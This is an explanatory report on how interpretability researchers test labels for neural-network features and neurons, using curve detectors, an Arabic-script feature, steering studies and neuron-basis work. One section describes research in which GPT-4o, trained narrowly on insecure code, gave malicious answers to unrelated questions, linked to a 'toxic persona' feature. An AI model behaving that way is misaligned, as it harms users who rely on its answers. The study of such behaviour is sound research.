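An output score from one neutral phrase can't show whether a steering effect carries over to other prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt and sometimes oppose the intended direction. It borrows the programming distinction between values and pointers. A value-like feature for Paris carries the same information whether the prompt asks for France's capital or compares tourist destinations. A pointer stores the location of something else, so the effect of changing a pointer-like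 feature should depend on what the prompt contains. Steering on a single prompt could make the two kinds of feature look identical.

### A steering test that read exactly zero

Toy models let researchers check a steering test against a known answer. In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* audited features in a small network that compresses 32 input numbers into eight and then tries to rebuild them. The network dropped the ten least important inputs and kept the other 22. Its weights show exactly which direction carries each kept input, so the audit could match each of those 22 directions to the closest one in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

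To test a match, the audit steers the direction while the input is absent and calculates a specificity ratio:

$$\text{steering specificity} = \frac{\text{average rise in the matched output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

If the matched output rises by 0.6 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the ratio is 30. A ratio near 1 means steering changed the matched output about as much as it changed the others on average.

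The first version of this test gave exactly zero for a direction that should have worked. The matching step had ignored sign, because a direction and its exact opposite lie along the same line. The steering step then always pushed forwards. In this case the main weight was −0.82, and the network's last step replaces negative numbers with zero. Simplified to that one weight, the output for a push of size $a$ is

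$$\max(0, -0.82a).$$

With $a = 1$ the output is 0, and with $a = -1$ it is 0.82. Anyone who tried only the positive sign would have wrongly concluded that the direction had no effect. The corrected software records the sign of each match and does not steer without it.

With the signs right, the audit found directions that could raise the output for an input without detecting that input. The network sometimes stores two inputs in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder learns a single feature for both. One such feature activated every time input 1 was present. Because a feature's activation can't be negative, it never activated for input 8, so ablating it had no effect on input 8. But steering it negatively raised the output for input 8 with a specificity of 310. Across five cases of this kind in two autoencoders, specificity ranged from 143 to 310, compared with a median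 of about 38 for all matched features in the better autoencoder.

A researcher who labelled that feature "input 8" after steering it would be right about what the negative direction does but wrong about when the feature activates. The network uses the direction for input 8, but the feature's activation doesn't track that input.

How often this happens is much less certain. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, up to 77% of all 22 pairs, including poor matches, had features that never activated for their input, though the abstract describes this as the rate among features that passed the usual matching threshold. A later rerun that counted only good matches found three of 18 such features in the degraded autoencoder and two of 22 in the better one. The audit also tried 83 handwritten concepts on GPT-2, but only seven matched a feature well enough to count. Their median steering specificity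 was 2.23 (95% interval 0.69 to 3.54), so a ratio of 1 remains plausible.

### Why the persona study steered both ways

Danilov and colleagues used steering to label features in Gemma-3-4B. They steered each feature by plus and minus twice its peak activation on 12 prompts, which asked about the Assistant, assigned it a character or requested a story. They generated three outputs for each prompt and sign, or 72 per feature. A language model described the effects, and the researchers kept a feature only if its effect was consistent in at least two of six groups of outputs.

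They preferred steering to ablation because other features or tokens may carry the same information as the ablated feature. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to it. Steering adds a signal, so other copies of the information can't mask its effect in the same way.

Steering in both directions also revealed effects that steering in one direction would have missed. Of the 92 features that made writing more vivid and literary, 11 brought back the Assistant when the researchers steered them negatively. One of these was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant conversations and in every requested story. Turning it up added poetic devices, while negative steering made the model sound like an assistant trying to write a story, often with a preamble. The feature therefore appears to help switch between speaking as a character and speaking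 as the Assistant, a role not covered by "literary style", which would have been a reasonable label from the positive results alone.

I find the case against ablation only partly convincing. If ablating a feature changes nothing, the cause may be redundancy, or the model may not rely on the feature. Steering can't show which is true, because adding enough of a direction can have a strong effect even if the model doesn't normally use it.

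Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering puts the model in unusual states and that they chose their fixed steering size by convention, to make the effects easy to read. They therefore draw conclusions from an effect's direction and consistency, not from how it grows with steering size. The labels also depend partly on the language model's judgement. In a check against a human annotator, the language model found 98% of the outputs that showed the described effect, and 90% of the outputs it flagged were correct.

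### States the model never reaches by itself

The main objection to steering is that large edits produce states that no text would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting behaviour. They suspected this was because they changed one feature while the related features that normally accompany it stayed off. When they set a feature to an extreme value, such as 100 times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

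Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that a label can pass a steering test at one steering size and fail at another. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered the feature while the model answered questions about its identity, and collected 96 answers at each steering size.

| Steering size | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
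|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken by a standard check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Turning the feature down to −1000 removed the disclaimers, but turning it up removed them too. At +500, the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. A researcher who tried only −1000 would have accepted the label.

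Some of that change was the text breaking down. The standard check, which looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, flagged nothing at +500. But only 12 of the 96 answers passed a stricter test, which requires reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 without steering. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gives a clearer example. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers and a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, while 89% of the answers still passed the stricter test. A search through 50 features in the Qwen model found no other coherent switch, so these cases prove that the problem exists but not that it is common.

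One reply to the objection is to take small steps. Guo and colleagues' gradients predicted the effects of small steps far better than those of steps well beyond a feature's highest activation. Danilov and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with steps of a quarter and a half of the average peak activation among the selected features. The effects of such steps are harder to judge from text, so they measured whether the steps moved the model's internal state along a line from the Assistant towards its role-play characters. All 11 of the literary features that could bring back the Assistant moved it in the expected directions at most later layers, by more than random features at similar angles to the line would have. This supports the labels without relying on extreme values, though it doesn't show that such small steps change what the model writes.

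Researchers can also keep the feature within its observed range by clamping it to a value it had on real text, as an interchange intervention does. The feature's activation is then realistic, but its combination with other activations may not be. For example, if a bridge feature is set to a normal strength in the middle of a soup recipe, the features that usually activate with it may be inactive. Staying within the observed range also rules out negative steering wherever a feature is inactive, because its activation is already at its minimum. The small steps in the persona study don't fully meet this standard, because some went below zero and a step based on the average peak could exceed the range of a weak feature.

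Random directions of the same size help to show whether an effect depends on the direction. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together in the Qwen model, seven of 72 outputs were recipes or instructions with meaningless codes in place of the content. Random directions that changed the state's length and angle by about as much produced such codes in six of 2,400 outputs, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the codes. But the random directions did reduce the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Almost any large edit will change something, so researchers who use this control should compare the kinds of change.

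In the persona study, Danilov and colleagues put 150 random directions through their steering test, and 86 had effects consistent enough to pass, so consistency alone is poor evidence for a label. The content of the effects was more informative. Only one of the 86 made the writing more literary, compared with 92 of the 529 selected features. None of the 86 brought out the Assistant's identity or habits, which the researchers take as evidence that such effects aren't a by-product of large edits. But only 15 of the selected features did so when turned up. If the random directions did so at the same rates in each layer, we would expect three or four cases, so finding none is only modest evidence.

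## Feature labels tested in several ways at once

Few labels have undergone more than one or two of these checks. The most thoroughly tested is probably "curve detector", which is also one of the oldest. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI spent months testing whether it was the right label for ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

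The researchers wanted to persuade sceptics that networks contain meaningful features at all. Curves suited this because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, split the label into four claims:

- Curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that often appears alongside them.
- The neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
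- It has no second, unrelated job.
- The ten neurons together cover every orientation.

To test the first claim, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained curves every time, even when the researchers also optimized for variety. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the activation, so a coincidence in the photographs can't explain the curves. But these images are extreme, and the neuron might behave differently on ordinary ones.

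Cammarata and colleagues examined one neuron, 3b:379, on photographs from the ImageNet collection. It was active in 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the neuron's visualization, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Many of the strongest images were clocks, so the label "clock" would also have fitted. To find out which part of each image mattered, the researchers multiplied the activations of the previous layer's neurons by their weights into 3b:379. They then drew what the contributing neurons respond to, and the drawings showed curves.

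Next, without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation, and images without a curve. The groups had clearly different activations, but the neuron also activated on many images that Cammarata hadn't classed as curves. The same drawing method revealed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found these hard to judge, partly because looking at so many curves left afterimages.

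That explanation may be right, but it is a little convenient. The previous layer contains simpler curve and line detectors, so a drawing of their contributions could look curved even when a person would see no curve in the photograph.

Most of the neuron's activations are weak, and clear curves are rare, so a simple count of activating images says little about the strong responses. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each image by its activation. If $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$ and $L$ is the set of images that fit the label, the weighted share is

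$$\frac{\sum_{x\in L}a(x)}{\sum_x a(x)}.$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of 90 images without curves and 100 on each of ten images with curves. Only 10% of the activating images fit the label, but those images account for $1000/1090$, or 92%, of the total activation. For neuron 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

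The researchers also drew their own curves, because photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for the photographs. Sharp corners activated the neuron partially when one side lined up with its preferred curve, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner. Barely visible changes in a curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. The label therefore doesn't reliably predict the neuron's response to a particular image, though it describes the neuron's general behaviour well.

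Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the next neuron's rose. The family had two large gaps in its coverage, and other neurons that respond to two orientations help fill them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) add three arguments based on the network's weights. Earlier line and curve detectors feed into the curve-detecting neurons in a sensible arrangement, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve-detecting neurons as expected, and a circuit with handwritten weights behaves much like the original. Olah and colleagues concede that the neurons could still, in rare cases, respond to something other than curves.

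None of this involves removing the curve neurons and checking how the network classifies images. Olah ran such a test on a different label and reports the result in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk. Removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

### A circuit written by hand

The handwritten circuit resembles a reverse engineer's rewritten function. The explanation behind it came from reading the trained weights. Neurons in the first layers detect edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into line fragments, then lines and small curves, and finally full curves. An early curve detector excites a later one with the same orientation and inhibits one with the opposite orientation.

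Cammarata and colleagues wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers according to this explanation. They didn't copy the trained weights, which would have made a match meaningless. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these artificial neurons with the trained neurons on drawn curves and reports that they approximate the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

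Writing the circuit by hand is a demanding test of whether an explanation is complete enough to work. A programmer can't tell from a phrase such as "combines edges into curves" what number to put in each connection. Drawn curves are a fairly easy test of the result, though, because plain drawings wouldn't reveal that the handwritten circuit handled colours and textures less well than the original.

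Similar behaviour does not prove that the two circuits work in the same way, since two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats this similarity as evidence that the explanation accurately reflects how the original circuit is organised, but the trained weights are better evidence for that.

A stricter test would replace the trained neurons with the handwritten ones and measure how well the whole network still classifies photographs. *200 COP in MI*, Nanda's list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, says that the researchers did insert the handwritten neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Nanda gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his expertise. His "mostly" is weak evidence, since his list also includes the question of how much performance a handwritten circuit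 can recover.

A figure would also need a baseline. Suppose the intact network classifies 70% of images correctly, the network without curve neurons 68%, and the network with handwritten ones 69%. The handwritten version retains almost 99% of the original accuracy but recovers only half of what the curve neurons contributed:

$$\frac{69-68}{70-68}=0.5.$$

### Labels that later checks changed

One neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, looked like another curve detector. It responded to drawn curves that faced upwards and, puzzlingly, to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it turned out to be detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that "tilted 3D circle" was a better description, though they admit that the choice is partly subjective.

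A researcher who trusted only one kind of image would have mislabeled either neuron 3b:379 or neuron 4a:406. The photographs for 3b:379 suggested the wrong label, "clock", and looking inside the images corrected it. For 4a:406, the photographs corrected a wrong label suggested by the drawings.

The labels of the original ten have proved more reliable, but later work has changed the account of how these detectors relate to each other. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps between the known ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that treats a block of several directions as its basic unit. A single block covered every orientation, while each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range.

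On this account, the network represents a curve's orientation as one continuous quantity, and each detector covers part of its range. A compiler can do something similar when it turns one function that takes an angle as an argument into several copies, each specialised for one angle. An analyst could name every copy correctly without realising that they came from the same function.

The block also explains an oddity. Some families of curve neurons can't tell an orientation from the one 180 degrees away. An angle $\theta$ can appear in a network as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which repeat every 360 degrees, but the block also contains components like $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. These repeat every 180 degrees, because

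$$\cos 2(\theta+180^\circ)=\cos(2\theta+360^\circ)=\cos 2\theta.$$

According to *Structuring Sparsity*, the neurons take input from these components. Their activations on test images had shown the ambiguity but not its source.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a feature for upper-half curves in a vision transformer, a network with a very different design from InceptionV1. Features for colour contrast fed into line detectors, which fed into a simple curve detector and then a more complex one. This supports the idea that networks commonly build curves from lines, although it can't confirm the label of any particular neuron in InceptionV1.

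### Arabic script in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a careful early test of a sparse autoencoder feature. The researchers trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One feature appeared to respond to Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Farsi and Urdu.

Arabic letters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. This allowed the researchers to score text without asking a person or a language model for a judgement. For a string $s$, the score was an estimate of

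$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, about 620 times its share of the text. Bricken and colleagues call its share of the active tokens specificity, which corresponds to label recall as defined earlier. Specificity ranged from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for activations above 5. The label is therefore nearly always right for strong activations and mostly wrong for the weakest ones, although Arabic script accounts for most of the feature's total activation.

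The feature also missed some Arabic text. In randomly chosen examples, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When the model split a letter into two tokens, the feature usually responded only to the last one. What the paper calls sensitivity, and this report calls label precision, was therefore imperfect. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic-script score was 0.74. Correlation combines both kinds of error, so it can't show how much each contributes.

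The score itself can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues built a similar score for a feature that responds to DNA sequences, and its correlation with the feature was 0.8. Some of the disagreement arose because the feature also responded to sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the score missed.

The researchers next tested whether the model used the Arabic feature. Its direction most strongly promotes Arabic characters and the tokens that often form their first halves. That wasn't conclusive, because the feature might be active only when other features had already made Arabic characters very unlikely, so they ablated it. Ablating it made predictions of Arabic text worse, both at high activations and at about half that strength. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

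They also gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and steered it by fixing the feature at its highest observed activation. The continuation changed in line with the label. The feature stayed within its normal range, unlike in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, though it would not usually be so active on a list of numbers.

Two further checks tested whether the feature was worth labelling separately. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the feature wasn't just a copy of that neuron. A second model, trained on the same text from a different random starting point, contained a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. The feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though it could still reflect a misleading pattern in the shared training text.

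This case is unusually strong but also unusually easy. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose features whose subjects are simple to define, and they point out that a comparable score for "text concerning fantasy games" would be hard to write. The model also has only one layer, so a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. In larger models, later layers can amplify, cancel or redirect the effect.

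### A toxic persona after narrow training

The label "toxic persona" is much harder to define. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

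Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal states before and after such training. They shortlisted features whose activations had risen, then steered the model with them to find which ones influenced its misbehaviour. The most influential feature activated strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggested its label.

Turning the feature up in the original model produced malicious answers, and turning it down in models that had become misaligned reduced such answers. Its activation helped to distinguish models that misbehaved broadly from those that didn't. These results are good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour and that training changes how active it is. The result from turning the feature down is especially useful because it suggests that the misaligned models were relying on it.

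The evidence for the word "persona" is weaker. A feature for hostile language, or for fictional villains' dialogue, would also activate on such quotations and could also make answers malicious. Researchers could distinguish these labels by testing the feature on a villain who speaks politely, an abusive comment that isn't a character's speech, and a neutral article that quotes abuse. If the feature represents a character that the model adopts, it should activate differently when the model insults the user than when the model quotes an insult.

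The researchers also used some of this evidence to find the feature. They searched for features that rose during bad training and had a strong effect when steered. Some features will score well on both measures by luck, so the fairest estimate of the feature's influence comes from models and prompts not used in the search.

### Replacing Mars with Earth

Researchers have since applied several checks to models that process both images and text. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts examined attribution graphs and grouped features that represented similar concepts or had similar effects. In one graph, they could trace a path from a picture of Mars to associations such as "space shuttle".

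The researchers then suppressed the features they had labelled as Mars and activated features from the graph for Earth. Later features and the final answer switched to Earth-related subjects. This is better evidence than ablation alone, because damaging the Mars features might have stopped the model from naming any planet. Here, the labels predicted both the loss of the original answer and what would replace it.

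It is less clear that the features specifically represent Mars. A feature for reddish, rocky landscapes could contribute to the same answer, and a picture of a desert on Earth would help test this. The grouping also isn't fully independent of the intervention. If experts group features partly by their effects on the model's behaviour, a later test of those effects is likely to agree with the grouping.

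*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a different claim, that a set of features accounts for the network's response to an abstract concept. It keeps the features in the proposed circuit and ablates everything else. The circuit was not sufficient on its own, since the network's output was about as poor as with all the features ablated, and no better than when a random set of the same size was kept.

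The researchers then restored other features, starting with the most active. Restoring only 3% to 4% of them brought back nearly the whole output. When a random set replaced the proposed circuit, no number of restored features was enough. The circuit therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, a distinction that a single ablation would not have shown. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer but weren't matched for activation. Many random features may have been inactive on the test images, which would make the random sets a weak comparison.

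### Which checks were independent?

| Label | Evidence about when it activates | Evidence about what it affects | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at a given orientation | Optimised images, sorted photographs, drawn curves, rotated photographs | Connections to later neurons, handwritten circuit | How much the neurons contribute to classification |
| Arabic script | Unicode-based score, similar feature in a second model | Promoted tokens, ablation, steering | Weak activations on other text |
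| Toxic persona | Activating examples, changes after training | Steering in both directions | Whether it represents a character or hostile content |
| Mars | Experts' grouping of features | Replacement with Earth features | Whether similar landscapes would activate it |

The number of tests a label passes can overstate the evidence for it. Suppose a wrong label has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If they all depend on the same mistaken judgement, the chance could still be close to 20%.

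The checks on the curve neurons can fail separately, because the drawn curves don't depend on the photographs and the trained weights don't depend on a person's judgement of either. This is why the disagreement over 4a:406 was informative. However, one of the study's authors sorted the photographs already knowing the proposed label, and later used the network's weights to explain some apparent failures. The result would have been more convincing if a second person with no stake in the label had also sorted the photographs.

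The Arabic feature's specificity and correlation come from the same Unicode-based score, so they don't count as two independent confirmations. The ablation is more independent, because the autoencoder was trained only on the MLP's activations, not on their effect on the output. None of these measurements relied on a language model to write or judge the label. By contrast, the work on the toxic persona used a language model to grade answers for misalignment. If that model graded hostile wording as harmful intent, it could have made the label look better supported in both steering tests.

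### The cost of one well-tested label

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them, and came to think a complete investigation would take a book. The longer study produced new methods and showed that the neurons are sensitive to tiny changes, but it didn't overturn the original label. The researchers say they had understood the basics at first glance.

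They take this as a reason for optimism, because a visualization and a few photographs take only seconds to inspect. Curves were an easy subject, though, and one label that held up in a favourable case is little evidence of how often first guesses are right. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compared visualizations to suggestive variable names and the weights to the program's code. For real confidence in a label, Olah recommended the kind of detailed investigation that the curve detectors had received.

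Olah estimated in the 2020 slides that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Symmetry reduces this work, because someone who understands one curve detector mostly understands rotated versions of it. Unrelated features, such as those for Arabic script and fantasy games, don't offer this shortcut.

Modern dictionaries make the gap much larger. Sorting 800 examples by hand for each of the 4,096 features in the one-layer model would take about 3.3 million judgements. The dictionary that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature had about 34 million features. If a person spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year, labelling them all would take more than 280 years.

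## What would make a feature label as trustworthy as a confirmed function name

Every check on a function name has a rough counterpart for a feature label, but the counterpart usually leaves more room for error.

| Check on a function | Nearest check on a feature | Errors it excludes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow cross-references to callers and data | Trace connections to earlier and later features | Labels that don't fit the surrounding parts | Chance connections, and guesses that support one another |
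| Call the function alone on chosen inputs | Run the model on fitting texts and near misses | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Features the model doesn't use, and triggers nobody tried |
| Patch out a call | Ablate the feature | Labels for jobs that don't depend on the feature | Backups that hide a real effect, and general damage that looks specific |
| Overwrite a return value | Steer or clamp the feature | Labels that predict the wrong effect | Mistakes about what normally activates the feature |
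| Compare outputs with a reference implementation | Replace the activations with those the label predicts | Labels that omit something the model needs | Confusion between concepts that always occur together in the test texts |
| Find the same function in another build of the program | Find the same feature in a separately trained dictionary | Features that exist only because of one training run | Mistakes that both dictionaries share |

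### Why the same check proves less about a feature

A function usually starts at one address and ends at its return instructions, so two analysts with the same binary will mostly agree on its boundaries. The calling convention shows where the function takes its arguments, so an analyst can supply any inputs and run it in an emulator without the rest of the program. Its outputs are exact, so one wrong answer in a test that ran properly is enough to reject the name `strlen`.

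A feature's input is the model's internal state, which depends on all the text so far. A researcher could give a sparse autoencoder an arbitrary list of numbers and get an activation back, but wouldn't know whether any text ever produces that list. So the researcher has to write a text and accept everything else the text changes. The output is also less exact, because activations vary in strength, and somebody has to decide how strong one must be to count and how many exceptions to allow before rejecting a label.

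A feature's boundary causes the most trouble. One dictionary might contain a feature for toasts, and a larger one might contain separate features for wedding and retirement toasts. When a label fails on a near miss, it may be wrong, or it may be right for a slightly different feature that this dictionary doesn't contain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of how to divide a network a core open problem, because the obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often don't match functional roles.

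### Neurons as units

A neuron is at least part of the network itself, so anyone with the weights gets the same list of neurons without training a second model. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) By contrast, the 2023 project in which GPT-4 labelled neurons in GPT-2 found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

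These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs, while Cammarata counts one job with an offshoot. The percentages also depend on the cutoff for weak activations, because a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

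*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested labels more directly, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9%. Agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. From a description alone, a language model could judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

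The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, so a label that is too narrow could still score well. Text that activates a neuron very strongly is good evidence of what the neuron responds to most, but it doesn't rule out other triggers. For example, an appendix to the same study describes a Colorado neuron that also activates on tornadoes in rare cases.

A neuron can seem less muddled when we look at its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's internal state at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. It adds "John" both times, although an automated description of when it activates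 doesn't mention John.

Critics soon questioned how far the sparsity result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons had no good label, more than 8,000 would be unexplained on every token.

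inneratom-ai also suspects that experts look tidy partly because the model has already sorted their tokens. In two models with experts, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. Neither was the model that Tigges and colleagues used, however, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% claim.

The choice of test text is another weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely. The post also suggests using reading the prompt as a baseline, to check whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour any better.

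Using neurons as units therefore removes most of the disagreement about where a unit begins and ends. People can still disagree about what counts as one job, and a neuron's label can be wrong in all the ways any other feature's label can.

### How evidence adds up

Some invented numbers show how much several imperfect checks can achieve together. Suppose that 30% of first-guess labels are right. A right label passes any given check 90% of the time, and a wrong one passes 30% of the time. If a label passes three independent checks, the probability that it is right is

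$$\frac{0.3\times0.9^3}{0.3\times0.9^3+0.7\times0.3^3}=\frac{0.2187}{0.2376}\approx 92\%.$$

Now suppose that the second and third checks merely repeat the first, perhaps because all three rely on the same language model's reading of the same texts. Their results add nothing, so the probability is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3}=\frac{0.27}{0.48}\approx 56\%.$$

Anyone who counted three passes in the second case would be far too confident. A failure also matters more than a pass here, since a pass multiplies the odds that the label is right by three and a failure divides them by seven. A label that passes two independent checks and fails a third has about a 36% chance of being right, barely higher than where it started.

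By contrast, a match on a cipher's 64-bit output, the kind of evidence Aligot looks for, multiplies the odds by about 18 quintillion. It would take 41 independent checks like the invented one to do the same. Even a correct label would pass all 41 only about 1% of the time, so it is impractical to reach that level by adding more weak checks.

Better checks help much more. If testing with near misses cut the pass rate of wrong labels from 30% to 5%, passing three independent checks would raise the probability that a label is correct to 99.96%.

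The cipher is also an unfair comparison for most labels. An analyst can confirm the name `aes_encrypt` by matching the function's outputs to those of a reference implementation, but `check_licence` has no reference implementation. The analyst has to build up evidence for that name from callers, data and runs of the program, much as for a label like "toxic persona". `check_licence` is therefore a more sensible standard for a feature whose label describes a purpose.

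Researchers can estimate how often their checks pass wrong labels by testing labels they know to be wrong. Shuffled labels are too easy to reject, so the wrong labels should be plausible rivals, such as "weddings" for a feature that responds to toasts. To estimate how often the checks pass correct labels, researchers can use toy networks with known features, although pass rates in a toy network may not carry over to a large model.

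### A demanding standard

A label would deserve about as much trust as a well-checked `check_licence` if it met six conditions:

1. It specifies when the feature activates, what the feature does to the output, and the texts and activation strengths to which these claims apply.
2. It correctly predicts activations on near misses and in rare contexts.
3. Researchers wrote down the effects they expected before they intervened.
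4. Ablation and steering both have those effects, and matched controls don't.
5. A separately trained dictionary contains a feature that passes the same tests.
6. The model still works nearly as well with the activations that the label predicts as with the real ones.

A label without a stated scope is hard to disprove, because its author can dismiss any exception as irrelevant. The "John" neuron shows why the scope should cover outputs as well as inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly recommends that machine-written descriptions of internal states have separate fields for what identifies a state and what it does. Anything in the second field would be marked as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. The scope should also state the range of activations, since the label "Arabic script" was nearly always right for its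 feature's strongest activations and mostly wrong for the weakest.

An example from Šekrst and Geld shows why near misses are useful for testing a label. Suppose a state is active on prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Prompts about Atlanta and Lubbock, a smaller Texan city, would help distinguish between these possibilities in a way that more prompts about Houston would not.

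Testing a label in rare contexts takes deliberate effort because ordinary samples seldom contain them. Yan and colleagues describe labelling as roughly the reverse of machine learning, since the aim is to find a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches a human concept. A label can therefore overfit the texts that suggested it, just as a network can overfit its training data. Unusual texts, including the odd prompts that testingthewaters lists, can expose this overfitting.

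Predicting effects in advance matters because almost any change in a model's output can look meaningful afterwards. The best example may be from Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Šekrst and Geld treat as their benchmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a graph suggested that it reached "Austin" through a feature for Texas. If that was right, putting California in place of Texas should produce "Sacramento", and it did. Nobody could have predicted that answer from a vague label such as "American geography". The features came from a replacement model, as Šekrst and Geld point out, but the answer came from Claude itself, so the prediction could have failed if the replacement model was misleading.

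A label should be tested with both ablation and steering, because ablation can miss a feature that has backups, and steering can change the output through a feature that the model doesn't normally use. Both tests need the controls from the earlier experiments: edits of the same size in other directions, features that are active about equally often, and tasks close to the one in the label.

Researchers can test whether a feature is real by training a second dictionary. The Arabic feature did well on this test, since a second model trained from a different starting point had a very similar feature. Researchers should look for a feature that passes the same tests rather than an identical direction, because a larger dictionary may divide the concept more finely. If it has one feature for wedding toasts and another for all other toasts, it still represents the concept, but no longer as a single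 feature. Neurons don't need this check, because everyone studying a model starts with the same ones.

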